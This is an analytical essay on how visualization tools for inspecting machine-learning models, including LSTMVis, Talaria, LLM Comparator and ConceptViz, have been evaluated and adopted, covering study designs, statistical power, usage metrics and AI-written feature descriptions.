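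The problem is worse than the reviewers suggested. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, and on some the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. They also tried points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud, which has no clusters. These runs agreed almost exactly, but they all showed the same dense and sparse areas, which were only noise, so a user who repeated the projection as a precaution would be falsely reassured. They suggest adding 1–5% noise to the data before each run and showing every point at its median position. Designers could adopt this easily, but nobody has tested whether it makes people read the maps more carefully.

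Wu and colleagues consider usage scenarios, which describe imagined users, legitimate but find real experts far more convincing. Two interviewees said a scenario isn't an evaluation at all. Several of the 30 papers presented scenarios as case studies, as the designers of Seq2Seq-Vis did with their example of a missing word.

### What a successful case proves

The defenders' best argument is that controlled experiments suit this kind of work badly, while case studies at least show people doing something close to their real work. An experiment needs many similar participants, a fixed task and something to measure, such as time. Experts in a specialised field are few and busy, and their tasks are open-ended. The researcher who discovered a missing feature with the What-If Tool wasn't looking for it, so nobody would have planned to time the search. Speed is also the wrong measure, because an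 engineer who spends an extra hour and finds the fault is better off than one who finishes quickly and misses it. Seven of the 17 interviewees added that it is hard to find a fair system to compare with.

Experiments are difficult to run, but that doesn't make case studies stronger evidence. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) calls a successful case an "existence proof". Such a case shows that a tool can help once. To show that the tool helps on average, researchers need many more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it.

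Subramonyam and Hullman read 52 papers on visualization for machine learning, including those on ActiVis, LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis and Summit. All 52 relied on case studies or usage scenarios, and eight measured users' performance. In 15, an expert acted on something the system had shown. Only 19 described how acting on the system's output affected the model, and the other 33 gave no concrete evidence of an effect. In several projects, the same experts advised on the design and then judged the result. Papers generally didn't say how many examples the team had tried before finding a good one, though the LSTMVis paper did.

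Subramonyam and Hullman object to the general claims that researchers base on case studies, not to case studies themselves, and they are right. The expert in the CNNVis case study finally found out why his training had stalled, so the system can help, but one case doesn't show how often other experts would succeed or be misled.

The practice has continued. *VibE* (2025) presents a system for finding groups of images that a model gets wrong. It concludes from six experts' feedback and case studies that visual analytics has a "critical role" in debugging models. All participants in the *ConceptViz* evaluation said in a questionnaire that they would use the system again.

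Researchers outside visualization are hardly stricter. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers that found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched only titles and abstracts for words such as "user interview", but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise it to only 7%. Some of the studies they found had two or three experts. *HiBug2* (2025), a machine-learning paper on finding a model's systematic errors, reports a user study with four practitioners, all of whom preferred the new method on all four criteria.

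### Data scientists who trusted the charts

The argument that experts are scarce is weaker for model builders than for, say, surgeons. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people at work, then recruited 197 others with machine-learning experience for a survey. They studied two tools for models trained on tables of data. One draws the curves of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the features of a more complex model.

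The 11 employees of a large technology company each used one of the tools on census data, with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The data contained the kinds of faults that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four participants noticed something odd. One noticed that the data listed federal employees under three names. Three noticed that two features recorded the same facts about education, and three noticed that the categories for working hours were arbitrary.

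That makes 11 successes out of a possible 44, even though the researchers asked about each of these features directly and counted any sign of suspicion as a success. Participants did better on two broader issues. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and eight saw that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve it. Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six issues. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the jump at 38 was "not sure why" it was there but decided it made sense.

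In the survey, participants answered questions about static images from one of the tools. About half saw images with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready to deploy. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about using the model.

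Kaur and colleagues registered their main comparisons in advance, so they couldn't pick out the most striking ones afterwards. Their study is strong evidence that data scientists misread such charts and trust them too much. It doesn't show that people would do better without the tools, because every participant had one. The researchers also didn't count how often participants reported faults that weren't there.

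Interaction might have helped Kaur's participants. *Gamut* (2019), by Fred Hohman of Summit and others, describes an interactive system for the same kind of additive model. The professional data scientists who tried it asked to use it in their work. But many of Kaur's participants were excited about their charts too, so this request is weak evidence that people read the display correctly.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

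Hutter and Pradel (2026) did include a group without the tool when they evaluated *AgentStepper*, their debugger for software agents. In these agents, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file, and reads the result. The debugger arranges these steps as two parallel conversations with one-sentence summaries, and shows how the code changes as the agent works. It doesn't show the network's internals, but its users also have to make sense of a large amount of data, because one run can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens.

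Six participants used the debugger and six read the raw logs in a code editor. All were computer science students or doctoral candidates, and the researchers balanced the two groups by experience. Participants had 12 minutes to find a known bug in one agent and another 12 for a bug in a second agent. In both tasks, three of five debugger users and one of six log readers succeeded. (The researchers left out one debugger user who already knew the agents.)

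Hutter and Pradel call both differences statistically significant, but the study is too small for much confidence. Four of the 11 participants found each bug. If the debugger made no difference, at least three of those four would be debugger users about 20% of the time (65 of the 330 ways to choose four people from 11). Combining the two tasks gives 6 successes in 10 attempts with the debugger and 2 in 12 without it, which looks more impressive but counts each person twice.

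In a third task, participants answered 14 questions about what an agent had done. The median score was 67% with the debugger and 64% without it. The debugger users still felt significantly more successful at this task, and their average frustration over all three tasks was 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the log readers. So a tool can improve people's experience much more than their understanding. Visual analytics researchers mostly collect opinions, so they would have trouble noticing the difference.

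*Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) has a more careful design. It tests a tool that helps programmers choose among automatically generated bug fixes. None of the 28 participants knew the researchers, and nobody told them which tool was new. Each person worked on three of four bugs, one with the new tool, one with an older tool and one with a plain list of fixes, so that seven people tried each combination of bug and tool. According to the paper's title, the new tool saved a third of debugging time. The study covered ordinary programs, but researchers could use the same design with neural networks.

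Other recent experiments are closer in subject but lack either human users or a group without a tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had AI agents predict how a language model's answers would respond to changes in its input. The agents worked either from transcripts alone or with one of three kinds of tool that read the model's activations. No tool improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, and two of the tools made one agent worse. The main test covered 1,294 claims, enough to detect a substantial benefit. People with a good display might still benefit even though the agents didn't. *PatchLens* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two interactive tools for learning how language models produce text, so it can show which tool teaches more but not whether either is better than using no tool.

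### What a decisive test would need

To test a system such as ActiVis properly, researchers would first plant faults in several models. They could mislabel part of a class, withhold a feature from the model, or choose settings that leave many neurons inactive. Participants would be told only that something might be wrong and could explore freely. Researchers would measure what participants found and treat speed as a secondary result at most.

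Some of the models should have no planted fault, because otherwise a participant who suspects every model would appear skilled at finding faults. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar balance, in which each participant checked two correct and two incorrect AI answers to maths problems.

A second group would examine the same models for the same time without the system. They should still have their usual tools, which now include AI assistants, so the system has to do more than beat a raw log. In the user study for *Raiven* (2026), a chart-making tool, seven experts compared it with an assistant of their choice, and six chose a version of Claude for the comparison. A third group could use the system with scrambled activations, much as Kaur and colleagues rearranged their feature names and interpretability researchers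 randomised networks to test salience maps. If this group did as well as the group with real activations, the benefit would have come from looking carefully at the model rather than from the activations.

The researchers would also have to count false findings. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, gave people synthetic data in which the true patterns were known. Over 60% of the insights that people reported were false. The more pictures someone examines, the more likely it is that one of them will look meaningful by accident. If each of 50 neurons independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is

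1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

*Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) cites another study, in which participants had specific tasks and the error rate was about 20%. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but open-ended exploration may well produce more false findings than a set task. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) recalls that Tukey, whose work inspired visual analytics, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. Sarma and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty can reduce false discoveries. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) offers statistical methods to limit false discoveries by AI agents that search for a model's behaviours.

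An invented result shows how much the count could matter:

| | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 80 | 48 | 40 |
| Reported faults that don't exist | 60 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 44% | 80% |

A researcher who counted only the planted faults would conclude that the system helps, but an engineer who had to follow up all 108 reports might prefer to work without it.

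Five participants would be far too few. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who find a fault with and without the system. If the system raises the share from 30% to 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90. Kaur and colleagues' 197 participants would have been enough for two such groups. The number falls if each person examines several models. For a system tailored to a dozen specialists, such a test is out of reach, and there the defenders of case studies have a point.

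Participants would also need time to learn the system. Experts took an hour or two to understand CNNVis, so a one-hour session would not be a fair test. Participants who found a fault in the model should then try to correct it, so that the researchers could report the model's performance before and after the correction, as Subramonyam and Hullman recommend.

The choice of faults could still bias the outcome, because designers will think of the ones their display shows best. Someone outside the team should choose them. Even a clear success would show only that model builders can use the system to find faults when they are given it, not that they would choose to use it in their everyday work.

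## How far model builders used the tools

The evidence on whether model builders chose to use these systems is patchy. It is also harder to interpret because researchers and companies use "adoption" to mean at least five things: visiting a tool's web page, copying its code, installing it for a company's staff, using it repeatedly, and changing a decision because of what it showed. Most published figures cover visits and copies because these are easy to count, although designers mainly hope to influence decisions.

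### The first 300 days of LSTMVis

Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online in June 2016, before its formal publication, and followed its reception for 300 days. They took the idea from Ben Shneiderman and Catherine Plaisant, who had recommended long case studies of visualization tools and argued that more users and more time would improve them. The LSTMVis team logged traffic on the project's web page, counted copies of the code, and collected comments and feature requests.

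About 5,600 people visited the page in the first week, or 800 a day. Nearly half the traffic came through social media, mostly from sites where the team had advertised. After 300 days the page had about 19,500 views. At least 5,600 of those came in the first week, so the page averaged at most about 47 views a day after that. Only 10% of visitors tried the online demonstration, and most of them only loaded the examples from the team's video.

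By then, about 400 people had starred (publicly bookmarked) the project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and more than 95 had forked it (made a personal copy of the code). Strobelt and colleagues describe the forks as copies made for custom modifications, but GitHub counts a fork even if its owner never changes or runs the code.

Few uses are documented, but they are more informative. One group applied LSTMVis to a network trained on business process records, and another used it to study vague language in websites' privacy policies. A high-school student contacted the team about using it to learn how recurrent networks work. The clearest example of a changed decision is still the genomics researcher, who adjusted his later experiments.

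Strobelt and colleagues conclude, fairly, that the interest was reasonable for such a specialised tool. However, their figures mostly measure the audience of a web page. They don't show how many people loaded their own models or came back a month later.

### Stars, forks and a notebook tool

In October 2024, LSTMVis had 1,211 stars and 254 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Visualization Toolbox for Long Short Term Memory networks (LSTMs)*. Its code had last changed in November 2021. Few people remove their star when they stop using a tool, so the total can keep rising long after most users have left.

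Summit attracted much less attention. Hohman's GitHub profile shows 118 stars and 17 forks for it. OpenTrain AI, a website that tracks the code behind research papers, dates the last change to the code to 23 January 2020, within a year of the paper's first appearance. A companion set of notebooks, presumably the starting point for anyone who wanted to apply the method to another network, had 15 stars and 5 forks. These numbers don't count people who opened Summit's finished graphs in a browser, as its designers intended. Seq2Seq-Vis's designers reported only early feedback from the first two months.

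BertViz, the most popular tool of this kind, is much simpler. It draws a transformer's attention weights as lines between words. It runs inside a notebook, a document in which programmers run code piece by piece and see each result directly below. Its repository dates from December 2018, shortly after BERT appeared, and had 8,200 stars and 882 forks by September 2026 (Star History, *jessevig/bertviz*).

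The table below compares star counts from various dates between 2024 and 2026. The TensorBoard count comes from PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to tensorboard*, the LIT count from SourcePulse's *lit by PAIR-code*, the What-If Tool count from Ecosyste.ms, and the Embedding Atlas count from Hohman's profile.

| Tool | What a user can look at | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Attention in a transformer | 8,200 |
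| TensorBoard | Training curves, the computation graph, embeddings | 7,200 |
| Embedding Atlas | Any large set of embeddings | 4,800 |
| LIT | Many aspects of almost any model | 3,593 |
| LSTMVis | Hidden states of a recurrent network | 1,211 |
| What-If Tool | Inputs and outputs of almost any model | 947 |
| Summit | Finished graphs for InceptionV1 | 118 |

Embedding Atlas has about 40 times as many stars as Summit. Fred Hohman worked on both, so the designer's skill doesn't explain the difference. Coming from Apple may have helped Embedding Atlas, but Neo, another Apple tool on his profile that displays a classifier's errors, has only 315 stars. A more likely reason is that people can load their own data into Embedding Atlas, whereas Summit's interface shows one network that Summit's developers had already processed.

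BertViz is also downloaded more often than LIT. DepScope's *bertviz* lists 3,101 downloads a week, or roughly 13,400 a month, while ecosyste.ms lists 6,641 for LIT in a recent month, though the two services counted at different times. LIT does far more than BertViz and has had 38 contributors, compared with six for BertViz.

A display's popularity is little evidence that it reliably shows how a model works. BertViz, for example, is popular but shows only attention, which had been found to indicate what translation models rely on in some cases but not others.

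### Millions of automatic downloads

In one month around the start of 2024, people and programs downloaded the What-If Tool's plugin for TensorBoard 5,613,773 times, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tensorboard-plugin-wit*. This is about 845 times LIT's monthly figure. Judged by downloads alone, the What-If Tool would be one of the most successful visual tools for machine learning.

According to its PyPI download page, *What-If Tool TensorBoard Plugin*, the What-If Tool was once part of TensorBoard's code. When its developers moved it to a separate package, they made TensorBoard depend on that package, so anyone who installed TensorBoard also received the What-If Tool, though most of them may never have opened it.

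The What-If Tool was also no longer in active development. Its last release was on 12 October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*, which lists 70 open issues. In the notes for version 2.13, the TensorBoard team called the plugin "unsupported" and directed its users to LIT because it had become incompatible with a library TensorBoard relied on. The code last changed in September 2024.

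Even without such bundling, download counts don't show how many people use a tool. Some organisations keep a complete copy of the Python package index, and these mirrors download every new release automatically, according to PyPI Stats. Automated tests add more downloads, because many reinstall every package each time they run. LIT's 6,641 downloads are probably closer to deliberate use than the plugin's millions, since only two other packages depend on LIT, but some of LIT's downloads must still be automated.

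In 2025, TensorBoard's data-loading component had 15.7 million downloads in a month (*tensorboard-data-server*, a page by Ecosyste.ms). Nobody can convert that into a number of people, but the gap between millions and thousands is too large for mirrors and tests to explain. TensorBoard is almost certainly the tool in this group that the most model builders have used. The downloads don't show which parts of it they use, so someone who only looks at the training curves counts the same as someone who studies a projection every day.

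Google has cut back some of its support for TensorBoard. It closed TensorBoard.dev, a website for sharing results, and the newest version listed on Google's *TensorBoard lets you watch Tensors Flow* is 2.20.0, from July 2025. In the release notes for versions 2.13 and 2.14, the team thanks a single contributor for several repairs to the Embedding Projector. This is some evidence that people use it, since people seldom repair software that they don't use.

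### Tools on company platforms

ActiVis was well placed for adoption because it ran on the platform where Facebook's staff already trained their models. The Next Platform, a trade publication, described it as "in production use at Facebook", but its report follows the paper closely and gives no numbers. Neither Kahng and colleagues nor Facebook appears to have published usage figures since. The only documented use is still the three one-hour sessions, and the only documented change to a decision is one data scientist's plan to try other training settings.

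Apple has been more open about one of its internal systems. *Talaria* (Hohman, Moritz and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for making models run efficiently on phones, tablets and watches. The tool translates a network into the operations that the device's hardware will carry out, then shows a table of the time, memory and power each one needs. A linked diagram shows how the operations connect, but the tool doesn't show what the network has learned. Users can also simulate ways of shrinking the network, such as quantization, which stores numbers less precisely.

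The paper explains the process with an invented engineer called Moira. Her network takes 42.68 milliseconds to process an image, and the product's limit is 34. She first quantizes every operation, but some become slower, and the total falls only to 35.83. She goes back to the original network and sorts the operations by running time. Quantizing the slowest gives 35.23 milliseconds, and then quantizing the next slowest gives 32.98. This meets the target while changing much less of the network, which matters because each change can make it less accurate. When she tests the result on a real device, it takes 33.35 milliseconds, close to the estimate.

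Apple's logs recorded 800 users of Talaria in the two years from autumn 2021, not counting its developers. Of these, 161 submitted more than 3,600 models, an average of about 22 each. The other 639 looked at models that colleagues had shared.

The Talaria figures are the best evidence of use for any of the tools, because they count people and models instead of downloads, and because they come from logs, which aren't skewed by politeness as users' own reports can be. But they are running totals, so someone who logged in once counts as much as someone who used Talaria daily. The largest jump in users came when the team showed some models to a wider audience for teaching.

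To learn about repeated use, the team surveyed 26 people who had used Talaria for one to 18 months. Most used it at least weekly. The team advertised the survey in email and chat groups connected with the tool, where regular users were most likely to see it, so the result can't be extended to the other 774.

The evidence that Talaria changed model builders' decisions comes from interviews with the seven people who had submitted the most models, so it doesn't cover people who tried the tool and gave up. All seven said that finding bottlenecks was one of their main reasons for using Talaria. Three had discovered operations in their networks that shouldn't have been there, such as redundant conversions between number formats, and could find and fix them faster than before. No published account of ActiVis shows users correcting faults in models they were working on, as these three did.

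By this last measure, the What-If Tool also did well, since two employees had used it to find faults that affected their own models.

### Why some tools spread and others didn't

The most obvious explanation is the work of setting up a tool. To load a new model into LSTMVis, a user has to prepare three data files and a configuration file that links them. The three files contain the hidden states for every word, a number identifying each word, and a dictionary that translates the numbers back into words. Anyone who trains ten versions of a model has to export the states ten times. LIT users have to write a data loader and a model wrapper, according to PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. Most Talaria users, by contrast, only had to open a colleague's link.

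Set-up can't fully explain why model builders made little use of the tools, because the online demonstration of LSTMVis required none and nine out of ten visitors still ignored it. The demonstration contained only the developers' models, and people who build models have limited reason to spend an hour on somebody else's. Use seems to depend on how much work it takes for model builders to see their own models.

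Another explanation is that model builders moved to notebooks and didn't want to leave them for a separate program. BertViz, which runs in notebooks, fits this explanation well. LIT and the What-If Tool fit it badly because they also run in notebooks, and LIT has fewer downloads than BertViz. Talaria is a separate website, but hundreds of people at Apple used it. Running in a notebook makes a tool easier to try, but seems neither necessary nor sufficient for people to adopt it.

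Changes in network design hurt some tools more than others. LSTMVis lost most of its potential users when language researchers replaced recurrent networks with transformers. BertViz gained from the same change and has stayed popular because language models still use attention. Summit's demonstration network, InceptionV1, was about five years old when the system appeared. TensorBoard's training curves work for any network that has an error to plot, so new designs never made them obsolete. These changes explain why use of specialised tools declined, but not why few people used them at the beginning. LSTMVis, for example, came out in 2016, when recurrent networks were the standard choice for language.

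Researchers also have little reason to maintain a system once they have published the paper, because reviewers at visualization conferences want new designs rather than repairs. As one would expect, Summit's code stopped changing within a year. LSTMVis, however, received updates for five years, some of them from outsiders. One volunteer adapted it to a newer version of Python, and another wrote a tutorial for Keras, a popular library for building networks.

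The academic reward system doesn't explain why Google let the What-If Tool lapse. Companies also move their staff to newer projects, and PAIR describes even LIT as the work of "a small team". A tool can keep its users after its developers stop working on it. The tracking website beam, on its *jessevig/bertviz* page, labeled BertViz "dying" because nobody had changed the code for eight months, but the tool was still gaining about ten stars a week in September 2026.

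Neglect does more damage when a tool performs complicated calculations. TensorBoard's developers had to fix the Embedding Projector's nearest-neighbour search twice because an error in it had made the projections incorrect. Users could hardly have noticed the error themselves, since nobody knows beforehand what a correct map of their data looks like. A similar error in an abandoned research system would remain unfixed.

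The last explanation is that many systems helped with questions that model builders rarely asked. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The interviewees' models assessed credit risk, detected fraud, ranked advertisements and predicted patient outcomes, among other things. Hong and colleagues distinguish builders from "breakers", who check that a model behaves as it should, and "consumers", who use its results to make decisions.

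In these companies, people with different jobs often made a model interpretable by discussing it. They compared their ideas of how the model worked and tried to build trust in each other as well as in the model. They did this while planning the model, while building it and after putting it to use. An engineer who has to persuade a bank's managers that a credit model is sound gets little help from a plot of hidden states. ActiVis, LSTMVis and Summit were all meant for experts who want to study a network's internals, which the interviews suggest is only a small part of making a model interpretable.

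How Hong and colleagues recruited participants may exaggerate this result. They began with acquaintances, asked them to suggest others, and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or who needed to explain their models to someone else. People chosen partly because they have to explain models will naturally say that doing so is important. Many participants also worked on problems such as credit scoring, where companies often use simpler models than neural networks. The study is a better guide to industry in general than to the specialists for whom Strobelt and colleagues designed LSTMVis.

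Talaria's history supports the same explanation from the other side. Before building it, the team surveyed 12 experts at Apple. All 12 named a measurement that they regularly checked, such as speed or memory use. Nine wanted help in finding the most expensive operations, and eight wanted to try out changes quickly. Talaria does these things. The ActiVis team consulted its users just as carefully, so consultation alone doesn't account for the difference, if there is one. (Facebook's unpublished figures might be excellent.)

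A more important difference may be that Talaria's users have to meet a target. If a network takes 42 milliseconds and the limit is 34, the engineer has to change something, and a tool that identifies the slowest operation saves work immediately. An engineer whose classifier confuses two kinds of question can look at its activations, but can also collect more data, try other settings or accept the error. Activations rarely point to a particular fix, so the user has to guess what they mean, train another model and see whether it does better.

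Of the five explanations, this one and the effort of loading one's own model fit the most cases. The evidence for both is indirect, because it comes from comparing a handful of tools that differ in many ways. Interviews with people who tried a system and abandoned it would be a much better test.

### Influence without users

A system that few people run can still affect what others build. Seq2Seq-Vis is the clearest example. Tenney and colleagues, who included Sebastian Gehrmann of the Seq2Seq-Vis team, loosely followed its steps in one of their case studies of LIT. Engineers who use LIT to look up similar examples are using an idea from Seq2Seq-Vis.

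Other designers took their experience to company laboratories. Hendrik Strobelt had moved from Harvard to IBM Research by the time he and his colleagues published their short paper on Seq2Seq-Vis in 2018. Minsuk Kahng, who had worked on ActiVis, later joined Google, where he worked on Sequence Salience. Fred Hohman went from Georgia Tech to Apple, where he led the paper on Talaria.

Coordinated views were the part of the earlier work that proved most useful in Talaria, which has no activations, projections or synthetic images. Nearly all of the seven heavy users relied on the table and the diagram together, and one called the link between them a favourite feature. Some also used the diagram to check that a network had the structure they intended, which the team hadn't expected. Users of the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer had made the same check several years earlier.

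It is hard to say how much the earlier systems contributed to this. Tzeng and Ma had already linked a network diagram to a view of the data in 2005, and a designer could easily have thought of connecting a table to a diagram without knowing of ActiVis. The careers of these researchers suggest that companies wanted people who could build such interfaces, but they are weaker evidence that any particular system changed how companies build their models.

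## Whether people still need to explore models by eye

LSTMVis became hard to use with more than 500 hidden states, and Anthropic's circuit tracing describes Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Looking at each feature for one minute, 40 hours a week, would take one person about 240 years. Programs can now do much of this work by writing descriptions of features, running experiments on models and reading the transcripts of AI agents. Some researchers conclude that a person has little left to find by browsing. Others reply that somebody still has to choose the questions, notice what nobody thought to ask about, and decide whether the program's answer is right.

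Not all visualization researchers favour browsing by eye. The organisers of a November 2026 IEEE VIS workshop in Boston, *GenAI, Agents, and the Future of VIS*, imagine agents that discover patterns and test hypotheses "at a speed and scale beyond human capability".

### Programs that describe features

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the use of a language model to write an explanation of each neuron in a network, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers extended the method to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. The one in *DECODE* turns 3,584 activations into 16,384 features. To describe a feature, a language model reads passages that activate it and states what they have in common.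 If a feature responds to "freind" and "recieve", the description should mention spelling mistakes.

A language model usually grades the description too. In one test, it has to use the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set. In another, it has to tell whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect performance scores 1.

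Recent accuracy figures for AI-written descriptions are high, such as the 95% that Tigges and colleagues reported, but their test was easy because it used random texts for comparison. Suppose a feature responds to the word "plant" in any sense, but its description is "vegetation". Nine of ten activating passages are about vegetation, one is about a factory, and ten random passages are about neither. A grader that follows the description gets 19 of the 20 right, which is also 95%, although the description is wrong about what the feature detects. A harder test would add passages about gardens that never use the word "plant".

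Researchers doing circuit tracing had labelled features by hand, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate this step too.

### Catching a wrong description

The factory example comes from *ConceptViz*, which won an honourable mention at IEEE VIS 2025 (*Best Paper/Poster Awards*, 2025). The system covers the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, with 16,384 features per layer and about 426,000 in total. A user types in a concept, and the program compares it with the AI-written description of every feature. It counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest features are in each layer, ranks the layers on each count, and averages the three ranks. The user then picks a layer and explores a UMAP map of its features. The map places features by their descriptions rather than their activations, so a feature with a wrong description appears in the wrong place.

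To expose such errors, ConceptViz ranks sample passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they resemble its description, then plots one ranking against the other. If the description is good, the points lie near the diagonal. One expert searched for "plant" and opened a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". A point far from the diagonal was a passage about a factory, and the expert concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant".

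The expert then strengthened the feature while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden, and the text filled with mentions of plants. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes about vegetation, but a sentence about a factory would have been a better test of the new hypothesis. The discovery also gives only limited support for browsing, because a program could have listed the passages with high activation and low similarity, and a language model could have read them.

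The user study doesn't show whether people still need to explore models by eye. Twelve computer science students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 exploring a concept of their own. They rated every part of the system above 4 out of 5, but no second group used a plain search box for comparison.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) makes a better argument for overviews by pointing out that examining features one at a time doesn't reveal families of related features or rare, isolated ones. People can't search for a family if they don't know it exists.

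DECODE, a visual analytics system from November 2026, gives people a narrower job. Kim and colleagues worry that language models both write and grade the descriptions, so their errors may go unnoticed. They take descriptions from three different models, split them into phrases and group the phrases with similar meanings. The agreement between the models is

consensus = (1/3) × Σ [(Eₖ − 1)/2] × Wₖ

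where Eₖ is the number of models that contributed to group k and Wₖ is the total weight of its phrases. Each model has a weight of 1 to divide among its phrases. Suppose each model writes one phrase, and two of them agree. Their group contributes (1/2) × 2 = 1, the odd phrase contributes 0, and the consensus is 1/3. If all three agree, it is 1.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree on the same mistake, so they add three grades for each description. One of the three models that write the descriptions also grades them, which makes the check less independent than it could be.

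The user then checks whether two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily, as two that both respond to tokens beginning with "sta" might. The user also checks whether the descriptions fit the passages. If they don't, the user decides whether the describing models failed to detect a pattern in the spelling or topic, or whether the feature has no pattern. Nobody could do this for 16,384 features, so the program first selects about 20 typical cases for the user to judge. It trains a classifier on the user's answers, asks the user about the cases that are hardest for the classifier, and labels the rest automatically.

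Three experts tried DECODE in a case study. The study can show that a few people can sort a large collection of features this way, but not that their labels are correct, because nobody knows the true description of a feature to check them against.

### From neurons to answers

Minsuk Kahng, who led the work on *ActiVis*, later worked on a system that shows no activations. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, a Google tool for comparing what two language models write. Its users are developers who have changed a model and want to know whether it has improved. Long answers seldom have a single correct version, and paying people to rate thousands of them is expensive, so the developers use another language model as a judge.

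In this method, called automatic side-by-side evaluation, the new model (A) and an established one (B) answer the same prompts, usually a few hundred to a few thousand. The judge reads each pair of answers, explains which is better and gives a rating from 1.5 ("A is much better") to −1.5 ("B is much better"). In the paper's example, it rates each pair six times, with the order of the answers reversed in half of them. Model A wins a prompt if its average rating is above 0.25, loses if it is below −0.25, and otherwise ties. If a judge slightly favors whichever answer comes first, it gives 0.5 three times and −0.5 three times, so the average is 0 and the pair counts as a tie.

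When a judge compares two models' answers, the result is a single number, such as a win rate of 54%. The LLM Comparator team talked to more than 20 engineers and researchers at Google, who wanted to know what explained that number and often loaded the results into spreadsheets to find out. More than half of the tool's screen is therefore a table of prompts and answers. Charts beside the table show which types of prompt each model wins on, which reasons the judge gives most often, and which phrases one model uses more than the other. If the judge calls one model's answers "more organized", the user can write a short function that detects bulleted lists and check whether that model simply uses more of them.

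A language model summarises the judge's reasons by generating ten labels, such as "is more concise", and the program matches reasons to labels. In a test on ten pairs of models, the labels covered only 43% of the reasons, so a user who reads only the labels misses more than half of them. Two standard clustering methods had similar coverage and matched reasons to labels less accurately.

Six Google employees used the tool on their own recent evaluations while the researchers watched. One hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them. Another read the lowest-scoring answers because the judge isn't always right. A third noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, saw that the judge had mentioned conciseness, counted the words and found several irrelevant answers of one or two words. This is good evidence that people notice things an average doesn't show. A program that flags very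 short answers would also have found them, but only if somebody had thought to check for them.

LLM Comparator was also popular. An earlier paper with the same main title (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) counted over 400 users in three months. After five months, more than 1,000 users had analysed over 2,500 evaluations. More than 280 users had looked at three or more evaluations, over 100 at ten or more, and over 10 at fifty or more. These logs are more informative than Talaria's because they show repeated use. The tool had the same advantage as Talaria, since many users only had to click a link that appeared when their evaluation finished.

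In a survey of 26 people who had used the tool several times, 22 were satisfied with how it let them read individual answers, but only 12 were satisfied with its search for patterns. These figures don't show that people used the tool for its charts. PAIR has archived the public version, but Google's staff may still use their own.

In an early design, a language model suggested how the two sets of answers differed and then tested the suggestion on every example. Kahng and colleagues dropped this feature because it was too slow and its accuracy was inconsistent.

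### Transcripts too long to read

Agents are hard to oversee because they produce so much text, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an article from the AI research laboratory Transluce. Agent logs are also inconvenient to read because they list actions in sequence but rarely record which earlier results each action used. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs these links and draws them as a graph, so that people can compare runs that reached the same point by different routes.

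Other systems are for people who supervise an agent while it works. *AdaLens* (2026) describes one that draws a data-analysis agent's investigation as a storyline. Its designers worked with three experts for six months and found that analysts who wanted to redirect an agent first had to reconstruct in their heads what it had done. VibeTrace, the system in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), lets users return to an earlier step of a coding agent's work and start a new branch there, much as Seq2Seq-Vis let users force a different word. One participant asked an agent to compare two designs for a chat program and saw in the display that one branch of the work contained three errors, which might have affected the comparison.

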